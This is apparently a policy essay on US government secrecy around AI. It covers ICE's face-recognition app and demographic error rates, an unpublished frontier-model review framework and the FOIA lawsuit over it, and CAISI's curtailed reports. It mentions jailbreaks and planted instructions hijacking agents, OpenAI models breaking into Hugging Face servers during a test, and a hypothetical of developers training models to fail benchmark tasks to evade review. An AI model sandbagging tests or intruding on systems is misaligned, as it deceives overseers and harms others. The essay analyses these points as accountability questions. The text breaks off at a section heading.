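If the biometric app ICE uses matches a US citizen to someone with a deportation order, the citizen may not know that a scan took place. DHS acknowledges in its privacy analysis that the app collects faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight*. A coalition letter from EPIC (2025) notes that DHS policy does not allow agents to rely on a face match alone for enforcement, but the citizen has no way of knowing what else the agents relied on.

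A person misidentified by Mobile Fortify can show a passport, but this helps only if they are carrying one and the agent trusts it over the app's result. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that the app had given two different wrong names for one woman in custody. The mistake became public because an official described it in court testimony.

Someone who later asks for the records will face several obstacles. FOIA lets agencies withhold law enforcement techniques if disclosure could help people evade the law. The Privacy Act gives people a right to see and correct their files, but it covers only citizens and permanent residents, and agencies can exempt law enforcement databases from it. ICE also has not written a privacy impact assessment of the app for the person to read. EPIC found that officials first decided the app needed one, then ruled that assessments of older systems were enough.

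An immigrant facing deportation can dispute the match before an immigration judge. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that these judges may generally consider evidence from an unlawful arrest, so showing that agents had no good reason for the scan may not help. It would help more to show that the app often makes mistakes with people of the immigrant's age, sex and ethnicity, but the immigrant would need test results to do that. M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact systems but does not require them to publish the results.

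### Why published error rates matter

The best evidence that such results matter comes from a government study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*, which Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in December 2019. They tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

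When comparing two photographs, many of the algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. False matches were also more common for women than for men, and for the old and the very young than for middle-aged adults. In searches of a mugshot database, Black women were the most likely to be falsely matched. Rates of missed matches, where an algorithm fails to recognize the same person in two pictures, differed much less between groups.

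Differences of this size matter more in a large database. Suppose someone who is not in the database has a chance f of falsely matching any one photograph in it. If the database holds N photographs and each comparison is independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If the chance of falsely matching photographs of two different people is one in a billion, a search of 10 million photographs produces a false match for about 1 person in 100. In a group for whom that chance is ten times higher, it is about 1 in 10. With 1.2 billion photographs, even the lower rate would produce a false match for 70 percent of people. The operator of a database that large has to require a closer resemblance before reporting a match, and will then miss more of the people it is looking for. To judge whether an agency treats people equally, an outsider therefore needs to know which algorithm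 it uses, how many photographs it searches and how close a match it requires.

The best algorithms have become much more accurate since the 2019 results. Even in 2019, Grother and colleagues found that a few search algorithms, including one from NEC, had no detectable difference in false matches between groups. That is encouraging for Mobile Fortify, but the tests used mostly posed photographs, whereas an agent may be photographing a frightened person through a car window.

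Later tests have found that the problem persists. The US Commission on Civil Rights concluded in 2024 that even the best algorithms were likely to produce more false matches for Black people, people of East Asian descent, women and older adults. In 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search their national database. At one setting, searches returned a false match for 0.04 percent of white subjects, 4 percent of Asian subjects and 5.5 percent of Black subjects. The police could correct much of this disparity by requiring a closer match, but only if they knew about it.

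NIST's public rankings of algorithms put pressure on companies and let buyers choose better products. Secret systems get less of this benefit. An intelligence agency can read NIST's results before it buys a commercial algorithm, but outsiders cannot compare the performance of an algorithm that the agency has built or modified for itself. Outsiders also cannot count on the newer government institutes that test advanced AI models to look for bias, since the British and American institutes have both dropped it from their work.

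### Deeks's double black box

The fullest account of why secrecy and AI are a bad combination is *The Double Black Box* (2025) by Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House national security lawyer. The two black boxes are the AI model, whose reasoning even its operators often cannot follow, and the national security agency that uses it, whose work the public cannot see.

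Americans have long tolerated national security secrecy because some people outside the public eye can check what the agencies do. Members of the intelligence committees, judges on a special surveillance court, inspectors general and the agencies' own lawyers have access to classified information. If an analyst put an innocent person on a watchlist in 1995, an inspector could read the file, question the analyst and judge whether the reasons were good enough. If an analyst does the same today on an opaque model's recommendation, the inspector may find only a score and an analyst who trusted it, with no explanation of how the model produced the score. Deeks argues that the usual overseers will therefore struggle to tell whether officials acted lawfully and competently, and to make them justify their actions.

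Her argument is strongest for individual decisions. An inspector can measure a model's error rates for each group without understanding how it works, by testing it on thousands of cases with known answers, as NIST did. Human judgment can also be hard to examine, and analysts sometimes invent reasons after the fact. An inspector does need access to the model, suitable test data and people who know how to run the test, none of which a security clearance guarantees.

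Agencies reply that disclosure helps their targets evade them. If smugglers learn that a risk score counts one-way tickets bought with cash, they will buy return tickets with a card. This is a good reason to keep secret which factors a model uses, and perhaps which cameras or angles defeat a face search, but a poor reason to withhold false match rates for each demographic group. Smugglers cannot change their ethnicity to avoid a match, and knowing that a group has a high false match rate is mainly useful to its innocent members, who are at risk of being mistaken for somebody else. NIST has published such rates since 2019 for algorithms that governments buy.

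They also reply that inspectors general, courts and congressional committees already oversee them, and this argument has some merit. Biometric Update's *New ICE mobile app pushes biometric policing onto American streets* reports that the DHS inspector general warned in February 2025 that relying on face recognition risked misidentifying people. But ICE began using Mobile Fortify three months later, before finishing its own testing. When senators questioned ICE's acting director about the app in a September letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2025), they had to rely largely on press reports to describe what it did. Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE’s Capacity for Abuse* (2026) reports that Representatives Delia Ramirez and Hank Johnson held a "shadow hearing" on ICE's technology on July 15, 2026. Members usually hold such hearings when they do not control the committee,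 and they cannot compel officials to attend.

The senators could ask about Mobile Fortify because leaked emails had revealed it. For a classified system, they would have had no press reports to cite, and most people it flagged would have had no reason to sue.

Deeks looks for additional checks from less usual sources, including the technology companies that supply the models. A company can see flaws in its own product that a committee would miss, and can refuse to let an agency use the product in certain ways. NSPM-11, which followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over such limits, instead requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The military has an obvious interest in software that a contractor cannot switch off during a war. But under this rule, a company that discovers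 its model is misidentifying people in a secret program can report the problem only to the agency running the program, and cannot fix it without that agency's permission.

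## The unpublished US rules for reviewing AI models before release

Companies that build frontier models also face government rules that the public cannot read. The rules come from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published.

### The text of the order

Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to create a test and a framework. The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's hacking and other cyber abilities and sets the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides which models cross the threshold, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department only consults on the design of the test, and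 the order never mentions CAISI, the department's model-testing center. National security framing therefore affected who makes the decision as well as what the public can learn about it. It also narrowed the criteria, because a model that could help someone design a biological virus but had weak cyber abilities would not qualify under the order's text.

The framework is voluntary. Developers can use it to ask whether a model qualifies, give the government early access, and help choose the trusted partners that get the model next. Under the order, the government's access starts up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports usually describe it as up to 30 days before release. The partners therefore get the model after the government and before the public, and the order does not limit how long they may have it before the public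 does.

Under its final clause, Section 3 does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, but officials keep whatever powers other laws give them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the result a system of "soft compliance", in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported her comments in 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* A company that disagrees with the NSA director cannot sue under the order, because its final section rules out any right enforceable in court.

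The order does not describe the framework as classified, but it does not require anyone to publish it either.

### What reporters learned about the framework

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was complete. As Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official added that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

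Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft of the framework. On August 4, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the framework's gaps reported that the companies were essentially relying on memory.

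Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about these meetings. They gave the following details to Axios for an August *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
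- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. The framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, even though OpenAI's models had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, during a July test. One person told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

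If these accounts are right, the framework's definition differs from the order's in two ways. It could cover dangers other than hacking, and it leaves out open-weight models, which the order does not treat separately. POLITICO also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Officials thus made a major choice in US AI policy in a document they do not plan to publish.

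The exemption is hard to explain on security grounds alone. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model after its release, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so testing before release is, if anything, more useful for open-weight models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), pointed out that a voluntary scheme was not the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. But that doesn't explain why the framework also exempts American developers of open-weight models. A better defense is that reviews would delay American open-weight models while Chinese competitors released theirs freely.

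Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of an oligopoly of closed models than of Chinese competition. Lobbying is another possible explanation for the exemption. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and advocates open models, met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before the August meeting, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nothing shows that Huang's visit led to the exemption, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did while the White House publishes neither the rule nor its reasons.

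### GOLD EAGLE

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. AI models can find flaws faster than people can fix them, and several companies may scan the same program without knowing it. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate this scanning, confirm that the flaws are real, and decide which need fixing first. The White House announced it on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE and said it had already begun receiving reports.

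Much of what GOLD EAGLE handles should stay secret until somebody fixes the flaws. But according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the White House also did not disclose which companies take part, on what terms, or under what legal authority. The program depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. These protections were due to expire on September 30, and a senior official acknowledged that without them the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run the clearinghouse in 2027. Congress therefore had to decide whether to extend the law, and perhaps how to fund the program, without a public account of how it worked.

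### The lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent the same request to ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), it asked for the framework's text and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. It also asked which companies were or might be taking part in each program, and what legal authority each program relied on. The group requested expedited treatment, which FOIA offers in urgent matters to organizations that mainly inform the public.

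Agencies have ten days to decide whether to expedite a FOIA request. On the tenth day, ONCD replied by email that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", but would release the records immediately after reviewing them, subject to FOIA's exemptions. Protect Democracy (2026) quotes the email in its court papers. The science office asked the group to deliver its request another way, and the other two agencies did not answer.

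Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is decided. It wanted the agencies to finish searching for the records by September 15 and release them, or justify withholding them, by September 30. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that winning later would be of little use because by then Congress would have voted on the 2015 law, California would have voted on its own AI standards, and more models would have gone through the review.

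The group stated in the complaint that it was not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The case is therefore only about whether the government may keep its rules secret.

Within two weeks, the science office released the first records, 132 pages that were almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. On September 15 the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs.

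ONCD's letter of October 30 answered for all four agencies and withheld everything. Bot Mutiny describes the 30 records in the accompanying index:

| Record | Pages | Date (2026) | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

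The messages listed in the index start five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing trusted partners before they had finished the rules for choosing them. The only record the government cites on its legal authority is a draft from nine days before Trump signed the order. That may be less damaging than it looks, because the government does not necessarily need a statute to ask companies to cooperate voluntarily. The index lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, so either the agencies have no such document or their search did not find it.

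In March, ONCD proposed its first FOIA regulations, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026), and affirmed its commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure of records to the public". As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the October claims.

### Whether the framework is classified

In August a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified, but in October the government withheld it under Exemption 1, which covers only properly classified records.

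The official may have been wrong or imprecise, and a judge would give an anonymous remark much less weight than a sworn declaration. But the remark fits how officials treated the document. They let companies mark up a draft, then showed the final version to invited staff but banned photographs. No press account of the meeting mentions security clearances. The 28 messages raise the same difficulty, since officials sent them to private companies, nearly all by email.

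Another possibility is that only part of the framework is classified, perhaps because it repeats details of the benchmark or the threshold. But FOIA requires an agency to remove the exempt parts and release the rest if it reasonably can. The government says it cannot separate out anything, which is hard to believe because the framework presumably repeats some of what is in the published order, such as the 30-day limit.

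Officials may also have classified the framework after Protect Democracy asked for it. Barack Obama's 2009 order on classification allows this if the information meets the usual requirements and nobody has already disclosed it to the public under proper authority. Officials must decide on each document separately, and the agency's head, its deputy head or a designated senior official must direct the decision or personally take part in it. An official may have a good reason to classify a document late, such as noticing only on a second reading that a paragraph reveals something dangerous. The rule exists because a request also gives officials a motive to classify something merely embarrassing. The August meeting probably does not count as disclosure to the public, but it weakens the argument that disclosure would do serious harm.

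A judge could settle much of this by asking who classified the framework, when, and at what level, or by reading its seven pages. However, judges seldom read withheld records.

If the Exemption 1 claim failed, the government could still try to withhold the framework under Exemptions 3 and 5, but both claims look weak. The 2015 law behind the Exemption 3 claim protects threat information that companies share with the government, and review rules written by officials are not obviously that kind of information. Exemption 5 covers drafts and private advice, but the framework was finished and officials had shown it to outsiders. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to apply the exemption to documents that outside parties had exchanged with an agency while pursuing their own interests.

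The government has a better case for withholding the other records. Exemption 5 is meant to protect documents like a draft order containing legal advice. The government also says it took the trusted partners' names from customer lists, which businesses normally keep private. It could still publish how many partners there are, what kinds of organizations they are and how it chose them.

### Secret tests and secret rules

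A public benchmark would be easy to cheat on. Developers usually want high scores, but here a low score lets them avoid the review. Suppose the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, and a model that completes 60 of them is covered. A developer whose model could complete 70 might train it to fail 15 of those, lowering its score to 55 while leaving its general hacking ability almost intact. If the tasks are secret, the developer has to make the model worse at hacking in general, which the government would want anyway. Publishing the tasks might also teach attackers new techniques, especially if the tasks use real flaws that nobody has fixed. Developers could also avoid the review by refusing to take part in a voluntary scheme, but companies want to stay in the government's "good graces", as someone familiar with the discussions told Axios.

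Keeping a benchmark secret also prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes, and a badly designed test could miss a dangerous model or delay a harmless one. Outsiders can no longer rely on CAISI's findings for comparison, because the administration has reportedly told it to stop publishing them, according to a June letter to the White House from a member of the U.S. Senate (2026). The government could let a few independent experts examine the test under secrecy terms, and publish tasks once it stops using them. On August 3, five other members of the U.S. Senate (2026), all Democrats, asked whether such experts could take part.

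These arguments do not apply to the rules. A developer that knows the rules can mostly just follow them, as intended, whereas one that knows the test questions can change its model's score without making the model safer. Some gaming is possible, since a company might publish a model's weights to escape a review that covers only closed models. But every published law has this problem, and the companies most able to exploit the loophole already know about it.

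The administration has not fully explained why it is keeping the framework secret. It did not answer when asked in August, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, and in October it gave only the legal grounds for each exemption. There are reasonable arguments for keeping parts of the framework secret. If it describes where the government stores unreleased models and how it watches for disloyal employees, publishing those passages would help spies. The Congressional Research Service also warns that sensitive model details held in federal systems could attract attackers. Officials may also want to change the procedure as they learn. In September, one told Axios that the White House was still working with industry on how to carry it out.

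None of this justifies withholding all seven pages. An attacker gains nothing from learning which office a company should contact, how long officials have to decide, or whether a company can challenge the result. In a letter organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a coalition of critics accepts that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but asks it to publish the standards, requirements and structure.

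Secrecy also makes the review less effective. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies outside the August briefing might not volunteer because they know too little about the process. Protect Democracy points out that safety researchers cannot tell whether the government tests for the kind of behavior that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed accounts of that incident within about six weeks, so it is possible to discuss a serious security failure in public without waiting years.

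The rules are also unfair to companies that have not seen them. The largest developers commented on a draft, but a small company may not know whether the rules cover its next model or what they would require. Before Trump signed the order, members of the U.S. House of Representatives had called for "clear, consistent criteria" on who should get access to advanced models. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to a rulebook that only technology companies have read, saying "it doesn't work," according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

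Competition with China is the administration's main reason for wanting a fast and flexible process, but the five senators think that secrecy about the rules helps China. They argue that customers who cannot predict when Washington might restrict an American model have a reason to build on Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. Their best evidence is that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. Investors were probably reacting more to the sudden loss of two leading models than to the lack of published rules, so this supports the argument only indirectly. The senators asked the administration to explain its standards, its legal authority and companies' options for appeal in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. The administration could publish the framework in the same way, with the storage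 arrangements and anything about the benchmark in a classified annex.

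## The halt to public reports from the US model-testing center

CAISI, a small office in the Commerce Department, was the public's main source for what the US government knew about advanced AI models before Executive Order 14409 put the NSA in charge of a classified benchmark. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports. It resumed within six weeks, but the new reports were about Chinese models.

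### From safety to security

CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, began as AI safety institutes around the time of the first international AI safety summit in 2023. In February 2025, the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. It said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as AI that helps people make chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

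The American institute got its new name, CAISI, in June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would work on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list did not include bias against groups of people, though CAISI later tested models for bias in favor of the Chinese government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that some private testers made a similar shift in focus.

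A small government office has good reasons to specialize this way. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent takes expertise, and sometimes classified information, that governments have and most universities lack. But a university can test whether a public chatbot rates job applicants differently based on their names.

But a university cannot test a model before its release, so once the two institutes stopped testing for bias, no public body with early access was doing so. The word "security" also draws attention to enemies, and some of the worst incidents have not involved an enemy. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during OpenAI's own test.

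### The DeepSeek evaluations

In September 2025 CAISI published the first comprehensive government comparison of DeepSeek's models with leading American ones, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

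- The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best.
- One American model, GPT-5-mini, performed about as well as V3.1 for 35 percent less money.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from their work. In simulations, they sent phishing emails and ran malware.
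- With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests. The American models answered 8 percent.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

These reports also serve competition with China, and the administration made little effort to hide this. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI's assignments from the White House include assessing the state of international AI competition, and its report covered prices and download numbers, which have little to do with safety. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win votes for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices. Still, a company choosing a model for its email system needs to know if that model is easy to hijack, whatever Lutnick's reasons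 for publicizing the finding.

CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation was less favorable to American companies. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, was about eight months behind the American frontier. But V4 cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, its closest American competitor on price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. CAISI probably would not have published that comparison if it existed only to promote American AI.

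The May report also shows why independent testing is useful. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, got a more mixed picture:

| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% |
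| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No, though some third parties may have seen them | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 60% |

V4 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the two public tests and much worse on the two with hidden questions. One possible reason is that V4's training data included the public questions, though the tests also measure different skills.

To combine many tests into one score, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. The chance that a model solves a task is

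p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts θ to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. If V4 had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time.

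### What stopped in June 2026

On June 9, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Journal* relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies.

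The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold a working attack, but CAISI's reports consisted mostly of scores. Knowing that GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of a set of hacking puzzles might help criminals choose a model, but it does not teach anyone to hack, and AI companies publish similar scores themselves.

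Rivalry between offices may also have played a part. The *Journal* called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought the order assigned work that CAISI was already doing to a new group.

The pause was short or had exceptions, perhaps for Chinese models. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on July 8 and released the results on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). On July 23, it released a joint assessment with UK AISI of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. All three models came out after the June instruction, so later press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its research were overstated.

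CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is as detailed as the reports from before the halt. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, roughly equal to an American model from six months earlier. In a set of ten tasks, the model never refused to help develop software attacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more readily than American models did. But none of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on it.

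The Kimi K3 assessment was narrower. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers explain that the way they had to run the model limited them to a few cyber tests. One was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours:

| | Average step reached | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
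| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest American models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access and told it to. They cautioned that their simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

CAISI does not publish reports on new American models. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let CAISI test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The administration did not disclose the terms, as *US to evaluate upcoming models* notes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from CAISI's publications how many tests of American models it has completed.

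This gap began before the June instruction. In November 2024, the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since the 2025 renaming, every evaluation of a specific company's models on NIST's list has covered a Chinese company. American models appear in those reports only for comparison, though the reports still provide some information about them. In the GLM-5.2 report, for example, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent.

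Before June, CAISI had also stopped publishing results on Chinese censorship and propaganda. Those results were prominent in the September 2025 report, but the May 2026 report covered only ability and cost. CAISI brought back security tests in July but not censorship tests.

### Two letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and that open findings help American researchers and testing companies build on one another's work.

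Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on August 13. He complained mainly about the missing censorship results (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat party talking points and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna also cited reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He asked Lutnick to explain and to say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

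Khanna warned that without these findings the US government could not properly assess Chinese models. That does not quite follow, because CAISI could run the tests and show the results only to officials. Budd's argument is stronger because it concerns people outside government. A hospital or software company choosing between a cheap Chinese model and an expensive American one cannot use results that only officials can see.

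Both men treated publication as a way to compete with China, though that competition is usually an argument for secrecy. Publication does not always help American companies. In July, for example, CAISI told customers that the best open-weight model is Chinese, which promotes Z.ai. But customers have more reason to believe CAISI's warnings about Chinese models if it also publishes results that favor them. Bad results for American models could drive customers to Chinese competitors, so neither man's argument offers much support for publishing those evaluations. The case for publishing them has to rest on safety and accountability.

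### American tests before British ones

UK AISI has continued to publish results on American models. It reported that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of its expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported on September 24, 2026, that the White House's ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

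A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official said the White House made this request for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI. The company said it was working with the government to expand access to more partners at home and abroad.

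If a model can find security holes in American government networks, it makes sense for the American government to examine it first. But the request also kept one of the most experienced testing groups away from new models, perhaps until after their release. The two countries' institutes had jointly tested a Chinese model only two months earlier, which showed that they could work together on sensitive cyber tests.

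On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give UK AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that representatives for Trump and the two companies did not immediately comment. The public learned of both the request and its reversal from newspapers.

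### A small office close to the White House

CAISI is not well placed to resist pressure. According to Khanna's letter, the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director in April 2026. Axios reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, then took over as acting director.

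In November, the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former officials. It puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Critics feared the White House might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

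Both could happen, and publication would make it easier to see whether the critics were right. Officials can rewrite the conclusion of an internal memo without the public knowing, but it is hard for them to soften a published report that includes its methods without somebody noticing.

According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no law gives CAISI its current duties, which include managing the agreements with AI companies and testing foreign models. Officials could therefore halt its reports without going to Congress. More funding would not change that, but Congress could require CAISI to publish at least a summary of each evaluation after the model's release.

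### What outside researchers can still check

Outsiders can check a good deal about Chinese open-weight models. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and run ExploitBench, which is public. Outsiders may also catch mistakes in published results. CAISI's own report lists a score of 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, while the joint assessment with UK AISI lists 24 percent. Different test setups could explain the gap, but readers can ask about it because both reports are public.

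The safety comparisons are harder to check. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested American models through their companies' services, which may add filters. It warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on safeguards. Some of the gap between Chinese and American models may therefore come from the companies' filters rather than the models.

Outsiders can usually test only the version of a closed American model that is on sale. CAISI measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, which shows more of what a model could do for someone who stole it or got past its filters. Without such results, the public has to rely on UK AISI, a few private testers with special access, and the companies' own reports. A company can choose the tests that make its model look good, much as DeepSeek's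 self-reported results made V4 look six months more advanced than CAISI's did.

Outsiders also cannot check whether a company released a model after CAISI warned against it. When a new American model comes out and CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether the model did well, did badly or was never tested.

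## The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models

Even the company that built a model may not learn why the government considers it dangerous. In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that forced it to withdraw its two most capable models but gave no reason. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, so people asked whether officials were protecting the country or punishing a critic. The answer depends largely on facts that the government kept secret.

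### The Pentagon dispute

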